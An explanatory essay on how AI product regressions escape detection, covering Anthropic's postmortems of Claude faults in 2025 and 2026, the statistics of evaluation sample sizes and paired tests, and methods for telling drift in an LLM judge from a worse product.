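Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes faults in the servers that run Claude. On 5 August, 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

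About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. This share can be far higher than the share of requests misrouted because each person sends many messages. Even at a steady misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

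The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third was harder to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) from a list of probabilities, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find the most likely tokens. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the fault, and Anthropic removed the workaround on 26 August because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

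Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, concerns the product built around the model. In Willison's (2026) summary, the complaints were about real problems in the harness, the software through which Claude Code uses the models, and the models themselves were not to blame.

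On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. The evaluations had detected slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, but also much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged the change worthwhile. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. A company that looked only at how many users changed the setting could have mistaken this for approval. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April after more customers objected.

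The second change was meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after a break. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that Claude can see why it made each edit. From 26 March, the software was supposed to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn. The bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive, and Anthropic believes it also used up people's usage limits faster than they expected. After the complaints began, engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

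On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed | What users got |
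|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | Stray foreign characters, syntax errors |
| Dropped tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | Answers of erratic quality |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | Less careful reasoning |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
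| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | Worse code |

### How a fault disappears in an average

Anthropic has not said how much worse the misrouted answers were. Suppose Claude normally succeeds at 80% of tasks and misrouting lowers its chance of success by 50 percentage points. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average success rate falls by 0.008 × 50 = 0.4 points, to 79.6%.

To detect a fall that small, an evaluation needs a very large sample. The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of the given size. For a success rate p and a fall δ, the number of independent trials that each version needs is roughly

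n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and δ = 0.004, n is about 157,000. A fall of 3 points takes about 2,800 trials, and the 8-point fall that 16% misrouting would cause takes about 390. Halving the fall quadruples the sample.

A finding of "no regression" therefore means little without the sample size. A team that ran 500 tasks on each version would miss a 3-point fall almost four times out of five. To show that a change is harmless, the team should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, say one point, and check that the confidence interval for the change in score excludes any larger loss.

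Running both versions on the same tasks makes the test more sensitive. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), of Anthropic, calls this a "free" reduction in noise, which works because models tend to agree on which questions are hard. Suppose the old version solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 770. If they ran different tasks, a gap that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). But if they ran the same tasks, the team can ignore those on which the versions agree. Suppose they disagree on 90, of which the old version alone solved 60 and the new version alone solved 30. A split that uneven would be very unlikely if the versions were equally good (p = 0.002).

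Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this comparison, known as McNemar's test, for checking that a cheaper way of running a model has not damaged it. How much it saves depends on the share of tasks whose result flips between versions. For an 80% success rate, the approximate numbers are:

| Tasks that flip | Tasks needed for a 3-point fall | Tasks needed for a 0.4-point fall |
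|---|---|---|
| 32% (results unrelated) | 2,800 | 157,000 |
| 20% | 1,700 | 98,000 |
| 10% | 870 | 49,000 |
| 5% | 440 | 25,000 |

When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command and the deliberate randomness in its answers switched off, 1.3% of its answers still changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%, and adding a modest amount of randomness raised it to about 20%. They could still detect a fall of 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions, though only narrowly (p = 0.025).

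They also suggest dropping questions that never flip when the model answers them repeatedly. On one large benchmark, this removed almost half the questions but kept more than 85% of the flips that two compressed versions of the model caused. It could miss problems like Anthropic's, though, because a bug that inserts Thai characters could spoil answers to the easy questions that were dropped because the model had always got them right.

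These sample sizes also assume independent trials, but test questions often come in groups, such as several about one text. Miller found that accounting for this grouping could triple the standard error, the usual measure of a score's uncertainty. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a reported standard error is half its true size, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raises one about a third of the time.

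Splitting the traffic by server type can help far more than pairing. At the August rate, about a dozen of 1,500 requests sent through the real system would be misrouted. If the logs record which type of server handled each request, engineers can compare that dozen with the rest. If the dozen succeed 30% of the time and the rest 80%, the difference is usually obvious even in so small a group. This works only if the engineers thought to record the server type and the records are in one place. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in government workshops named logging across distributed infrastructure as an obstacle. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops with over 250 participants and on 87 papers.

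### Faults that a larger test would still miss

A larger sample helps only if the fault can occur in the test. If an evaluation sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server, none will be misrouted, however many it sends. Anthropic ran regular evaluations before the 2025 bugs, but its promise to run them continuously on "true production systems" suggests that the earlier tests did not follow the same path as users' requests.

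In 2026, many employees used internal builds of Claude Code for testing new features, rather than the build that customers used. An internal experiment with message queues made the deleted-reasoning bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed Claude's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. The bug also appeared only in sessions left idle for more than an hour, which an automated test does not create when it runs a task from start to finish without a break. Human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug.

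A test can also trigger a fault and still record a success, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It may write a line with a syntax error, run the program, read the error message and correct the line. If a bug disrupts 10% of tasks and Claude recovers in nine out of ten of those, the success rate falls by only one percentage point, although users see errors in one task out of ten. Engineers could detect more of these faults by also counting errors, tool calls and tokens per task. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an article about an independent tracker, points out that a falling pass rate with a jump in tool calls may mean the model is thrashing.

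Engineers can test an evaluation by breaking something on purpose to see whether the evaluation detects it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* builds on a method that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference is a false alarm, and includes changes with a known effect, which the test should detect. Anthropic says it has developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, but its post gives no detection rates for them.

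### The drop that one evaluation found

The 3% drop led Anthropic to remove the length limit immediately. In its post, Anthropic did not say how many tasks the evaluation contained, how many other evaluations it ran, or whether 3% means percentage points. The number of evaluations matters because a broader search produces more false findings, as it would have in the search for the goblins' cause. With 20 independent evaluations of a harmless change, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. Testing every line of the prompt separately further multiplies the number of comparisons.

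The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each evaluation. With 20 evaluations, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold for each from 5% to 0.25%, and the sample needed to detect a 3-point fall rises from 2,800 to about 5,300. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models with such a correction and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were no longer statistically significant. Kübler and colleagues instead simulate how large the worst drop among all the evaluations would be by chance. Their method works best when a change harms only one kind of task. If the harm is spread across many, pooling all the questions is more sensitive.

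Anthropic's finding is more believable than a single bad result out of 20 because scores on the same evaluation fell for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the models' errors were independent, the chance that any of 20 evaluations would raise a false alarm for both would be about 5%. The true chance is probably higher because the models are related and faced the same tasks. Users' earlier complaints also support the finding, although some were about the other two faults.

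The reversal was sensible even if the evidence was weak. Deleting one instruction is easy, and if the drop was a fluke, the downside is that users read somewhat longer answers. Anthropic could then have repeated the evaluation on new tasks to check whether the effect was real. The 3% drop is much weaker support for a general claim that length limits harm coding.

Testing one line at a time can also miss faults that several lines cause together. Anthropic says that the length limit reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, much as OpenAI's flattering update combined changes that had each looked good alone. Removing a line from the full prompt can expose such a combination, but testing the line on its own may not. If a fault disappears only when two lines are both removed, engineers have to test pairs of lines, and a 100-line prompt has 4,950 pairs.

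### Users as the detector

In both episodes, users noticed before the evaluations did, because they were using the real product in all its states, including sessions that had been idle. But complaints are a noisy signal. If, for example, 2% of normal answers and 20% of misrouted ones draw a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the complaint rate from 2% to 2.1%, too small a change to notice. Misrouting 16% raises it to 4.9%. This matches the 2025 episode, in which Anthropic could learn little from the early reports and then saw a spike when misrouting increased.

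Reports also come from an unrepresentative group. A workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected only "people who are unhappy" to answer pop-up surveys. When a user does complain, the engineers still need an example to examine. Anthropic's privacy controls protect people who discuss private matters with Claude, but they also restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not simply search for bad answers. Participants in the NIST workshops raised the same conflict between privacy and monitoring, and nobody there offered a general solution.

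Some users supported their complaints with measurements. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) posted an analysis, written by Claude, of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Between late January and mid-February, Claude read 6.6 files for each edit it made. From 8 to 23 March it read 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read. A company could monitor counts like these across all its users without labeling data or having anyone read the conversations.

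The analysis is much weaker as a diagnosis. The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's postmortem. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 that month, and the user went from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more across many projects. Either change could have altered the ratio. The analysis attributed the decline to a change that hid Claude's thinking from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this change affected only the display, not the thinking itself.

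The press figures are no easier to interpret. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security company Veracode found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks done by Opus 4.7, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1. These figures compare two models, so they don't show whether a fault made one product worse, and detecting a one-point difference reliably would take about 39,000 tasks per model. Nolan also reports that another security firm, TrustedSec, measured a 47% fall in Claude's code quality by tracking defects, security issues and completed tasks. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall that large in any sizeable sample, but she doesn't say how the firm combined the three measures.

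Regular tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems. The Marginlab tracker runs 50 programming tasks a day through the public version of Claude Code, and early in 2026 qwesr123 reported in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* that it showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month. To count as significant, a change in the pass rate must reach 13.8 points over one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points over a week's 350, or 2.3 points over 1,400. A real change of exactly the threshold size would be detected only about half the time. The length limit was in place for four days, or 200 tasks, for which the threshold is near 7 points, so the tracker would probably have missed a 3-point fall. Checking the tracker every day also raises the chance of a false alarm.

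### What Anthropic changed

After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised continuous quality tests on its production systems, more sensitive evaluations and better tools for investigating feedback while preserving privacy. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also replaced the approximate method of choosing tokens with an exact one, which it said was slightly less efficient.

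In its 2026 postmortem, Anthropic promises to have more staff use the exact public build of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of removing individual lines. It will gradually release changes that might trade intelligence for something else, with a soak period in which they run for a while before reaching all users.

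A soak period with real users would have given the deleted-reasoning bug time to appear, because some users would have left sessions idle. Waiting might not have exposed the length limit, which had already passed several weeks of internal tests with too narrow a set of evaluations. Live sessions also seldom have true labels, so Anthropic would have to rely largely on complaints and indirect measures such as how often users interrupt Claude.

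There is a little evidence that the earlier promises helped. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could "immediately" confirm that its API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, was unaffected. In 2025 it had needed weeks to find faults at that level. Continuous production tests may explain the difference, but Anthropic does not say in its post how it checked. Those tests did not prevent a second round of complaints, because the new faults were in Claude Code itself. Repairs did not clearly become faster either. The lower default effort lasted 34 days and the deleted-reasoning bug 15, compared with 30 days before Anthropic began to fix the misrouting in 2025.

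Anthropic also tried its automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the regressions. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the deleted-reasoning bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This result covers only one known bug, and a reviewer that flagged every change would also have found it. A fairer trial would mix old bugs with harmless changes and count the false alarms.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who said that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic removed its word limits, and whose workaround seemed to improve the results. The instructions that the user quoted, such as "short and concise", are not the word limits, so they do not show that the reversal failed. InfoQ treats the improvement as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the user's account includes no controlled comparison.

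Participants in the NIST workshops wanted monitoring teams to set a performance baseline and then a threshold at which a deviation triggers a review. Neither postmortem gives such a threshold. Without one, the next time a score falls slightly, engineers will again have to decide after seeing it whether the fall is large enough to act on.

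## Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Anthropic controlled the tests it used to look for faults in its own product, but a company that grades its chatbot with another company's model can't be sure that the grader has stayed the same. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the average grade of the same 977 student essays by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that switched judges between two year groups would have seen grades fall steeply even if both groups wrote equally well.

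When the online shop's scores fall, the chatbot may have got worse or the judge may have been updated. If the shop guesses the wrong cause, it will either withdraw a chatbot that works well or ignore a real fault.

Requesting a specific version of the judge helps, but doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (addresses where software sends requests to a model) at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the model's probabilities for possible first tokens of its answer. These probabilities always fluctuate a little, so the researchers counted only shifts far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, and none affected OpenAI's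 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, although Nebius AI said that it makes changes regularly.

This check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. Neither method shows whether a judge's grades have changed, because a change in hardware or software can alter the probabilities slightly and leave the grades unchanged.

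### Re-grading answers that never change

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a monitor that tries to tell a changed judge from a changed product. A cheap judge grades every answer the product gives. A strong judge, which costs eight times as much per answer, grades a random sample of them. At regular intervals, the strong judge also re-grades an answer from an anchor set that people labelled before monitoring began.

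Combining the two judges' grades can give a more precise estimate for the same money. Suppose the cheap judge gives 1,000 answers an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the strong judge grades a random 300 of them. If the strong judge's grades for those 300 are 0.10 lower on average than the cheap judge's, the estimate for all 1,000 is 0.70. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Because the 300 are chosen at random, the estimate would, on average over repeated samples, equal the strong judge's average for all 1,000 answers, even if the cheap judge is poor. The estimate varies less from sample to sample when the cheap judge predicts the strong judge's grades well.

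Li estimates quality separately for each topic and grading criterion, because a fault can affect only one of them. In one test, only the helpfulness of answers about creative writing got worse. A monitor that pooled all the topics never raised an alarm, even when the strong judge graded 30% of the answers.

A worse product cannot affect the anchors because they are stored text. If the shop's chatbot starts giving wrong answers about refunds, this week's answers get worse, but the anchor set still contains the answers that staff read before launch, with the same labels. Apart from chance variation, their average grade can change only if the judge changes. For each anchor, Li compares the judge's grade y with the human label h:

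g = (y − h + 1) / 2

This puts the gap between the judge's score and the staff's on a scale from 0 to 1. If staff gave an answer 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.50, g is 0.375. The judge grades all the anchors at the start, and the average g becomes the baseline, so a judge that was always harsh does not count as changed.

The shop doesn't need human labels to detect a new judge. Because the labels stay the same, they cancel out, and the change in the average g is half the change in the judge's average grade. The shop could instead compare the new judge's grade for each anchor with the old judge's grade. Sunkavalli did this for five changes of judge. Re-grading 20 essays was enough to catch four of the five at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, took about 100 essays. The shop still needs human labels to find out whether the new judge is better or worse than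 the old one.

### Why a repeated 5% test raises false alarms

If the shop tests the anchors' average at the usual 5% significance level each time it re-grades one, every test adds to the risk of a false alarm. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated an experiment on two groups of pupils who did not differ, with 100 checks as the data came in. In 37.6% of the simulations, at least one check found a significant difference. The chance of a false alarm can reach 100% if the checks can go on forever, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015).

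Li ran a version of this test that uses a rolling window of recent anchors, and calls it the industry default without citing a survey. It raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. A stricter threshold for each test works when the number of tests is known, but a monitor has no planned end, so that number is unknown.

### Betting that the judge has changed

Li's alternative is an e-process, which treats the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains that choosing when to quit cannot make a fair game favourable.

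Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. If this happened more than 5% of the time with an unchanged judge, the gambler would end up with more than 1 unit on average, and the game would not be fair. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often anyone checks. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939.

After each anchor, the monitor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

e = 1 + λ × (g₀ − g)

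where g₀ is the baseline, g is the new anchor's value and λ is the size of the bet. Suppose g₀ is 0.5 and λ is 0.4. An anchor with a g of 0.375 multiplies wealth by 1.05, and one with a g of 0.625 multiplies it by 0.95. With an unchanged judge, gains and losses balance on average. With a stricter judge, g is usually below the baseline and the gains can compound.

The monitor must choose λ before it sees the anchor's new grade. Li calculates it from earlier anchors, as their average deviation from the baseline divided by their average squared deviation, and caps it so that wealth can't fall below zero. A second bet with the sign reversed gains when the judge becomes more lenient. With R grading criteria there are 2R bets, any of which could raise a false alarm, so the monitor waits until one of them reaches

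2R / α

where α is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm. For one criterion and an α of 5%, the threshold is 40. If each anchor multiplies wealth by 1.05, the alarm comes after 76 anchors. At one anchor for every ten answers, that is 760 answers.

Li's own tests used five criteria on the main dataset, an α of 10% and one anchor for every five answers. The threshold was therefore 100, and at the same rate of growth the alarm would come after 95 anchors, or 475 answers.

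### Deciding which one to blame

The product monitor uses similar bets on the estimated quality of current answers. It raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that quality has fallen more than 0.05 below its usual level. Li combines the two alarms in a simple rule:

- The verdict is "judge" if the anchor alarm sounds, unless the product alarm sounded more than W answers earlier.
- The verdict is "system", meaning the product, if the product alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W answers.
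- The verdict is "none" if neither alarm sounds.

The guard window, W, is needed because a stricter judge lowers the grades of both new answers and anchors, so it can set off both alarms. Suppose a stricter judge sets off the product alarm at answer 700 and the anchor alarm at answer 900. Without a window, the shop would blame the product at answer 700. With a window of 300 answers, it would still be waiting when the anchor alarm sounded, and would correctly blame the judge.

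The anchor alarm also has to come soon enough. In one of Li's tests, every grade from the strong judge fell by about 0.25 and the window was 50 answers. With 200 anchors and one re-graded every five answers, the alarm typically came 120 answers after the judge changed, and the rule never identified the product as the cause when only the judge had changed. With 50 anchors and one re-graded every 20 answers, the alarm came after 420 answers, and the rule wrongly identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs.

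Monitoring the product more closely makes this mistake more likely, because the more answers the strong judge grades, the sooner a stricter judge sets off the product alarm. In another test, increasing the sample from 10% to 30% of answers raised the share of wrong verdicts from 7% to 33%.

A shop could avoid most of this by re-grading 200 anchors as soon as the product alarm sounds. This would cost 31 cents at Li's prices and immediately reveal a large change in the judge. The guarantee against false alarms still holds, because each extra anchor drawn at random is another fair bet if the judge hasn't changed. The shop would still have to re-grade anchors regularly to catch a judge that becomes more lenient, because leniency raises the product's scores and doesn't set off the product alarm.

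### What Li's tests found

Li used 1,498 stored answers from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Google's Gemini models graded each answer once per judge setup. Li then used the stored grades to simulate streams of 1,200 answers, with any change starting at answer 300. The strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded 30% of the answers and re-graded one of 200 anchors every five answers. Li repeated the tests with the same settings on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries.

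One judge change, a switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash, raised average grades by up to 0.07. The anchor alarm detected it in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2, after a median of 498 answers, and in 50 of 60 runs on TL;DR. With 50 anchors and one re-graded every 20 answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The rule never attributed this change to the product, but Li acknowledges that this was partly a result of the setup, because the product monitor detects only falling scores.

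A harder test used a stricter prompt that told the judge to reserve the top grade for flawless work and to choose the lower grade when in doubt. This cut average grades by up to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.23 on TL;DR. The table gives the verdicts with a guard window of 300 answers, in 60 runs for each row and dataset.

| What changed | HelpSteer2: none / system / judge | TL;DR: none / system / judge |
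|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 58 / 0 / 2 |
| Product only | 17 / 41 / 2 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge only | 0 / 3 / 57 | 0 / 0 / 60 |
| Both | 0 / 7 / 53 | 0 / 0 / 60 |

On HelpSteer2, Li counts 110 of the 120 runs with a changed judge as correct. With a window of 50 answers, the count was only 91. But in 53 of the 110, the product had also got worse, and the verdict "judge" does not indicate this. Li chose this rule because, in Li's view, nobody should trust the product alarm until someone has checked the new judge. Seven of the ten errors were in runs where both had changed, so blaming the product was half right. For a company worried about withdrawing a healthy chatbot, the relevant error rate is 3 in 60, from the runs where only the judge had changed.

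On TL;DR, all 120 verdicts were "judge". Li's abstract gives 240 out of 240, but the results table has only these 120 runs. Grades dropped more on TL;DR, so the anchor alarm went off sooner, after 205 answers instead of 370.

Li also compared three ways of monitoring the same HelpSteer2 anchors. One was Page–Hinkley, an older method that adds up deviations from the baseline and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Li set that threshold using runs in which nothing had changed.

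| Method | False alarms | Switch to Flash caught | Median delay | Stricter prompt caught | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 498 answers | 97% | 370 answers |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 130 answers | 73% | 138 answers |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 555 answers | 65% | 530 answers |

The e-process caught slightly fewer switches to Flash here than in the main results, where it caught all 60. The rolling z-test was much faster, but in 16 of 60 runs it raised an alarm before anything changed. After a few false alarms, a team would probably stop investigating them.

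### What the monitoring costs

Li measures cost as a fraction of the cost of having the strong judge grade every answer. The cheap judge adds 0.125, the 30% sample 0.30 and the anchors 0.20, for a total of 0.625. Li reports a cost of about 0.64 with a 50-answer window, and 0.68 to 0.71 with the 300-answer window that produced the 110 correct verdicts.

In a cheaper setting, which costs 0.21, the strong judge grades 2% of answers at first and more as evidence of a decline builds up. It re-grades an anchor only every 20 answers. In Li's test of a mild decline in one topic, this sampling method missed the decline in 95% of runs.

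The savings are also small in absolute terms. At Li's prices, the strong judge grades 100,000 answers for $156, and the 0.64 setting saves $56 of that. In the test with a mild decline, grading everything caught 98% of cases, compared with 72% for the 30% sample, and took a little over half as long. A small company would probably do better to have the strong judge grade everything and add the anchors. Sampling makes more sense for a product that gives many millions of answers, or for a judge that has to read long transcripts.

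### What the anchors can miss

Li's paper is a single-author preprint, and its streams are only partly real. The grades come from real models, but Li simulated the product's decline by drawing answers that the strong judge had graded low and the cheap judge high. The 60 runs also reuse the same stored grades in different orders, so a result of 60 out of 60 shows that the order hardly matters but is much weaker evidence about a supplier's next update. The switch to Flash was a move to a smaller model, whereas an unannounced update might change the grades less and need more anchors to detect.

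Stored grades also hide the judge's inconsistency. In Li's simulations, an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same grade. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had the same version of GPT-4.1 judge the same pairs of answers twice, with deliberate randomness switched off. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result changed on 21.2% of the 500 prompts. With a live judge, a baseline from a single round of grading would be slightly off, and an e-process that runs for long enough could flag that error as a change. Grading every anchor several times at the start would make this less likely.

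A long period without change may delay the alarm. Li's judge always changed after about 60 anchors, but a real one might stay the same for months. The size of each bet depends on the average deviation so far. If that average covers all earlier anchors, as Li's description suggests, then with 60 anchors before the change and 60 after it, the average is half the true shift. With 6,000 before and 60 after, it is about 1% of the shift, so the bet is tiny and wealth hardly grows. Restarting the bets every month would keep them responsive, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

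The anchor test also measures only averages across all topics. Li warns that it could miss a judge that has changed only on answers about code, for example, or one that raises some grades and lowers others. When Li switched to Flash, the average grade for correctness on HelpSteer2 moved by only 0.008, although 30% of the individual grades changed. Some of those changes may be ordinary inconsistency of the kind Yorke found. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) uses frozen anchors to identify the kind of change before the new judge grades anything important.

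The anchors' labels can also become outdated. Once the shop has shortened its return period, some of them are wrong, and a judge with an updated rubric may set off the alarm even though its judgments are correct. Li recommends having people re-label the anchors periodically and then calculating a new baseline.

The anchors also cannot reveal when an unchanged judge misgrades a new chatbot, as the judge in Fiedler's comparison misgraded Gemma. If the judge gives the new chatbot lower scores because of its style, the verdict is "system", even though the product may be no worse.

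### Paying for fresh labels instead

The shop can avoid some of these problems by having people continually label a few current answers. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine such labels with cheaper ones from another model. In their experiments, each step brings 16 new cases. One has a true label, and the second model labels the other 15. The true label corrects for that model's mistakes on average. The monitor calculates a lower bound on the error rate since launch and raises an alarm when this bound exceeds the original error rate by more than a set margin. As with Li's e-process, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit.

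They tested their monitor on a small language model answering benchmark questions that became harder from step 200. The model's true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor, which used labels from another model alongside human labels, raised the alarm at about step 500. A monitor that used only human labels did so at about step 530, so the extra model saved about 30 human labels out of 530. The delay depended on which model supplied the extra labels. With GPT-4.1, the alarm came at step 461 on average, compared with step 528 for the weakest model they tried.

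Zhang and colleagues assume the true labels are correct and do not check whether the labelling model has changed, but their method largely corrects for such a change. If the labelling model becomes stricter at step 300, its labels shift in the same way for cases with and without a true label, and the correction removes the shift on average. There is no need to determine whether the labelling model or the product changed, because the monitor's estimate is always corrected using current human labels.

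This requires a steady supply of those labels. If the shop labelled one answer in 16, it would use 200 labels, as many as Li's whole anchor set, in 3,200 answers. Labelling answers less often would save money but delay the alarm. The alarm also depends on the average error rate since launch, so it takes longer to go off when a fault begins after a long period with few errors.

If the shop can't label answers all the time, it could do so only when one of Li's alarms sounds. Staff could then grade a random sample of that week's answers and compare their own grades with those from before launch. This would also cover the case Li's rule leaves open, where the judge has changed and the chatbot has also got worse.

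## Replacing the judge or rewording its rubric

An anchor set can alert the online shop to an unannounced change by its supplier. Often, though, the shop itself switches to a newer judge or rewrites the rubric. It then knows what changed and when, but not whether it can still compare new scores with old ones.

*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that the same eight stored answers averaged 0 out of 10 under one version of a judge, 8 under the next and 10 under the third. The first version marked all eight as breaking the required format, while the later two marked none. The paper advises teams to keep the versions of both the judge and its prompt constant, and never to pool scores across versions.

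### Origin, order and resolution

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Guijia Zhang and Harry Yang distinguish three ways a new judge can differ from an old one. Suppose a judge scores five research proposals, and a funder accepts the two with the highest scores.

| Proposal | Old judge | New judge: origin changed | New judge: order changed | New judge: resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
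| B | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Best two | A, B | A, B | B, D | four tied |

If only the origin changes, all scores shift by the same amount, and the funder can recalibrate by subtracting one point. If the order of the proposals changes, the funder has to rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one. If resolution is lost, the scores bunch together and no longer separate good proposals from bad ones, so the funder should not use the new judge. In this case the average score, which most people would check first, reveals only the change in origin, the easiest of the three to fix.

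Zhang and Yang write the score of an item x as

score = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, w is the weight of each criterion, b is a constant and g converts the total into the reported score. A change in b moves the origin, a change in the balance of weights in w can change the order, and a flatter g loses resolution.

Suppose one proposal gets 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another gets 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 6.8 and 5.9, so the first proposal ranks higher. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, they are 5.6 and 6.8, so the second does. In general, old totals can't be converted into new ones, because two proposals with the same old total can have different new totals.

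### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang tested judge upgrades in three families of open-weight models. The judges scored 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions that human reviewers had rated for soundness. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors: 12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary. The table gives the shifts in scores, measured in standard deviations.

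| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on wider pool | Top 30% that changed | Pairs tied under new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |
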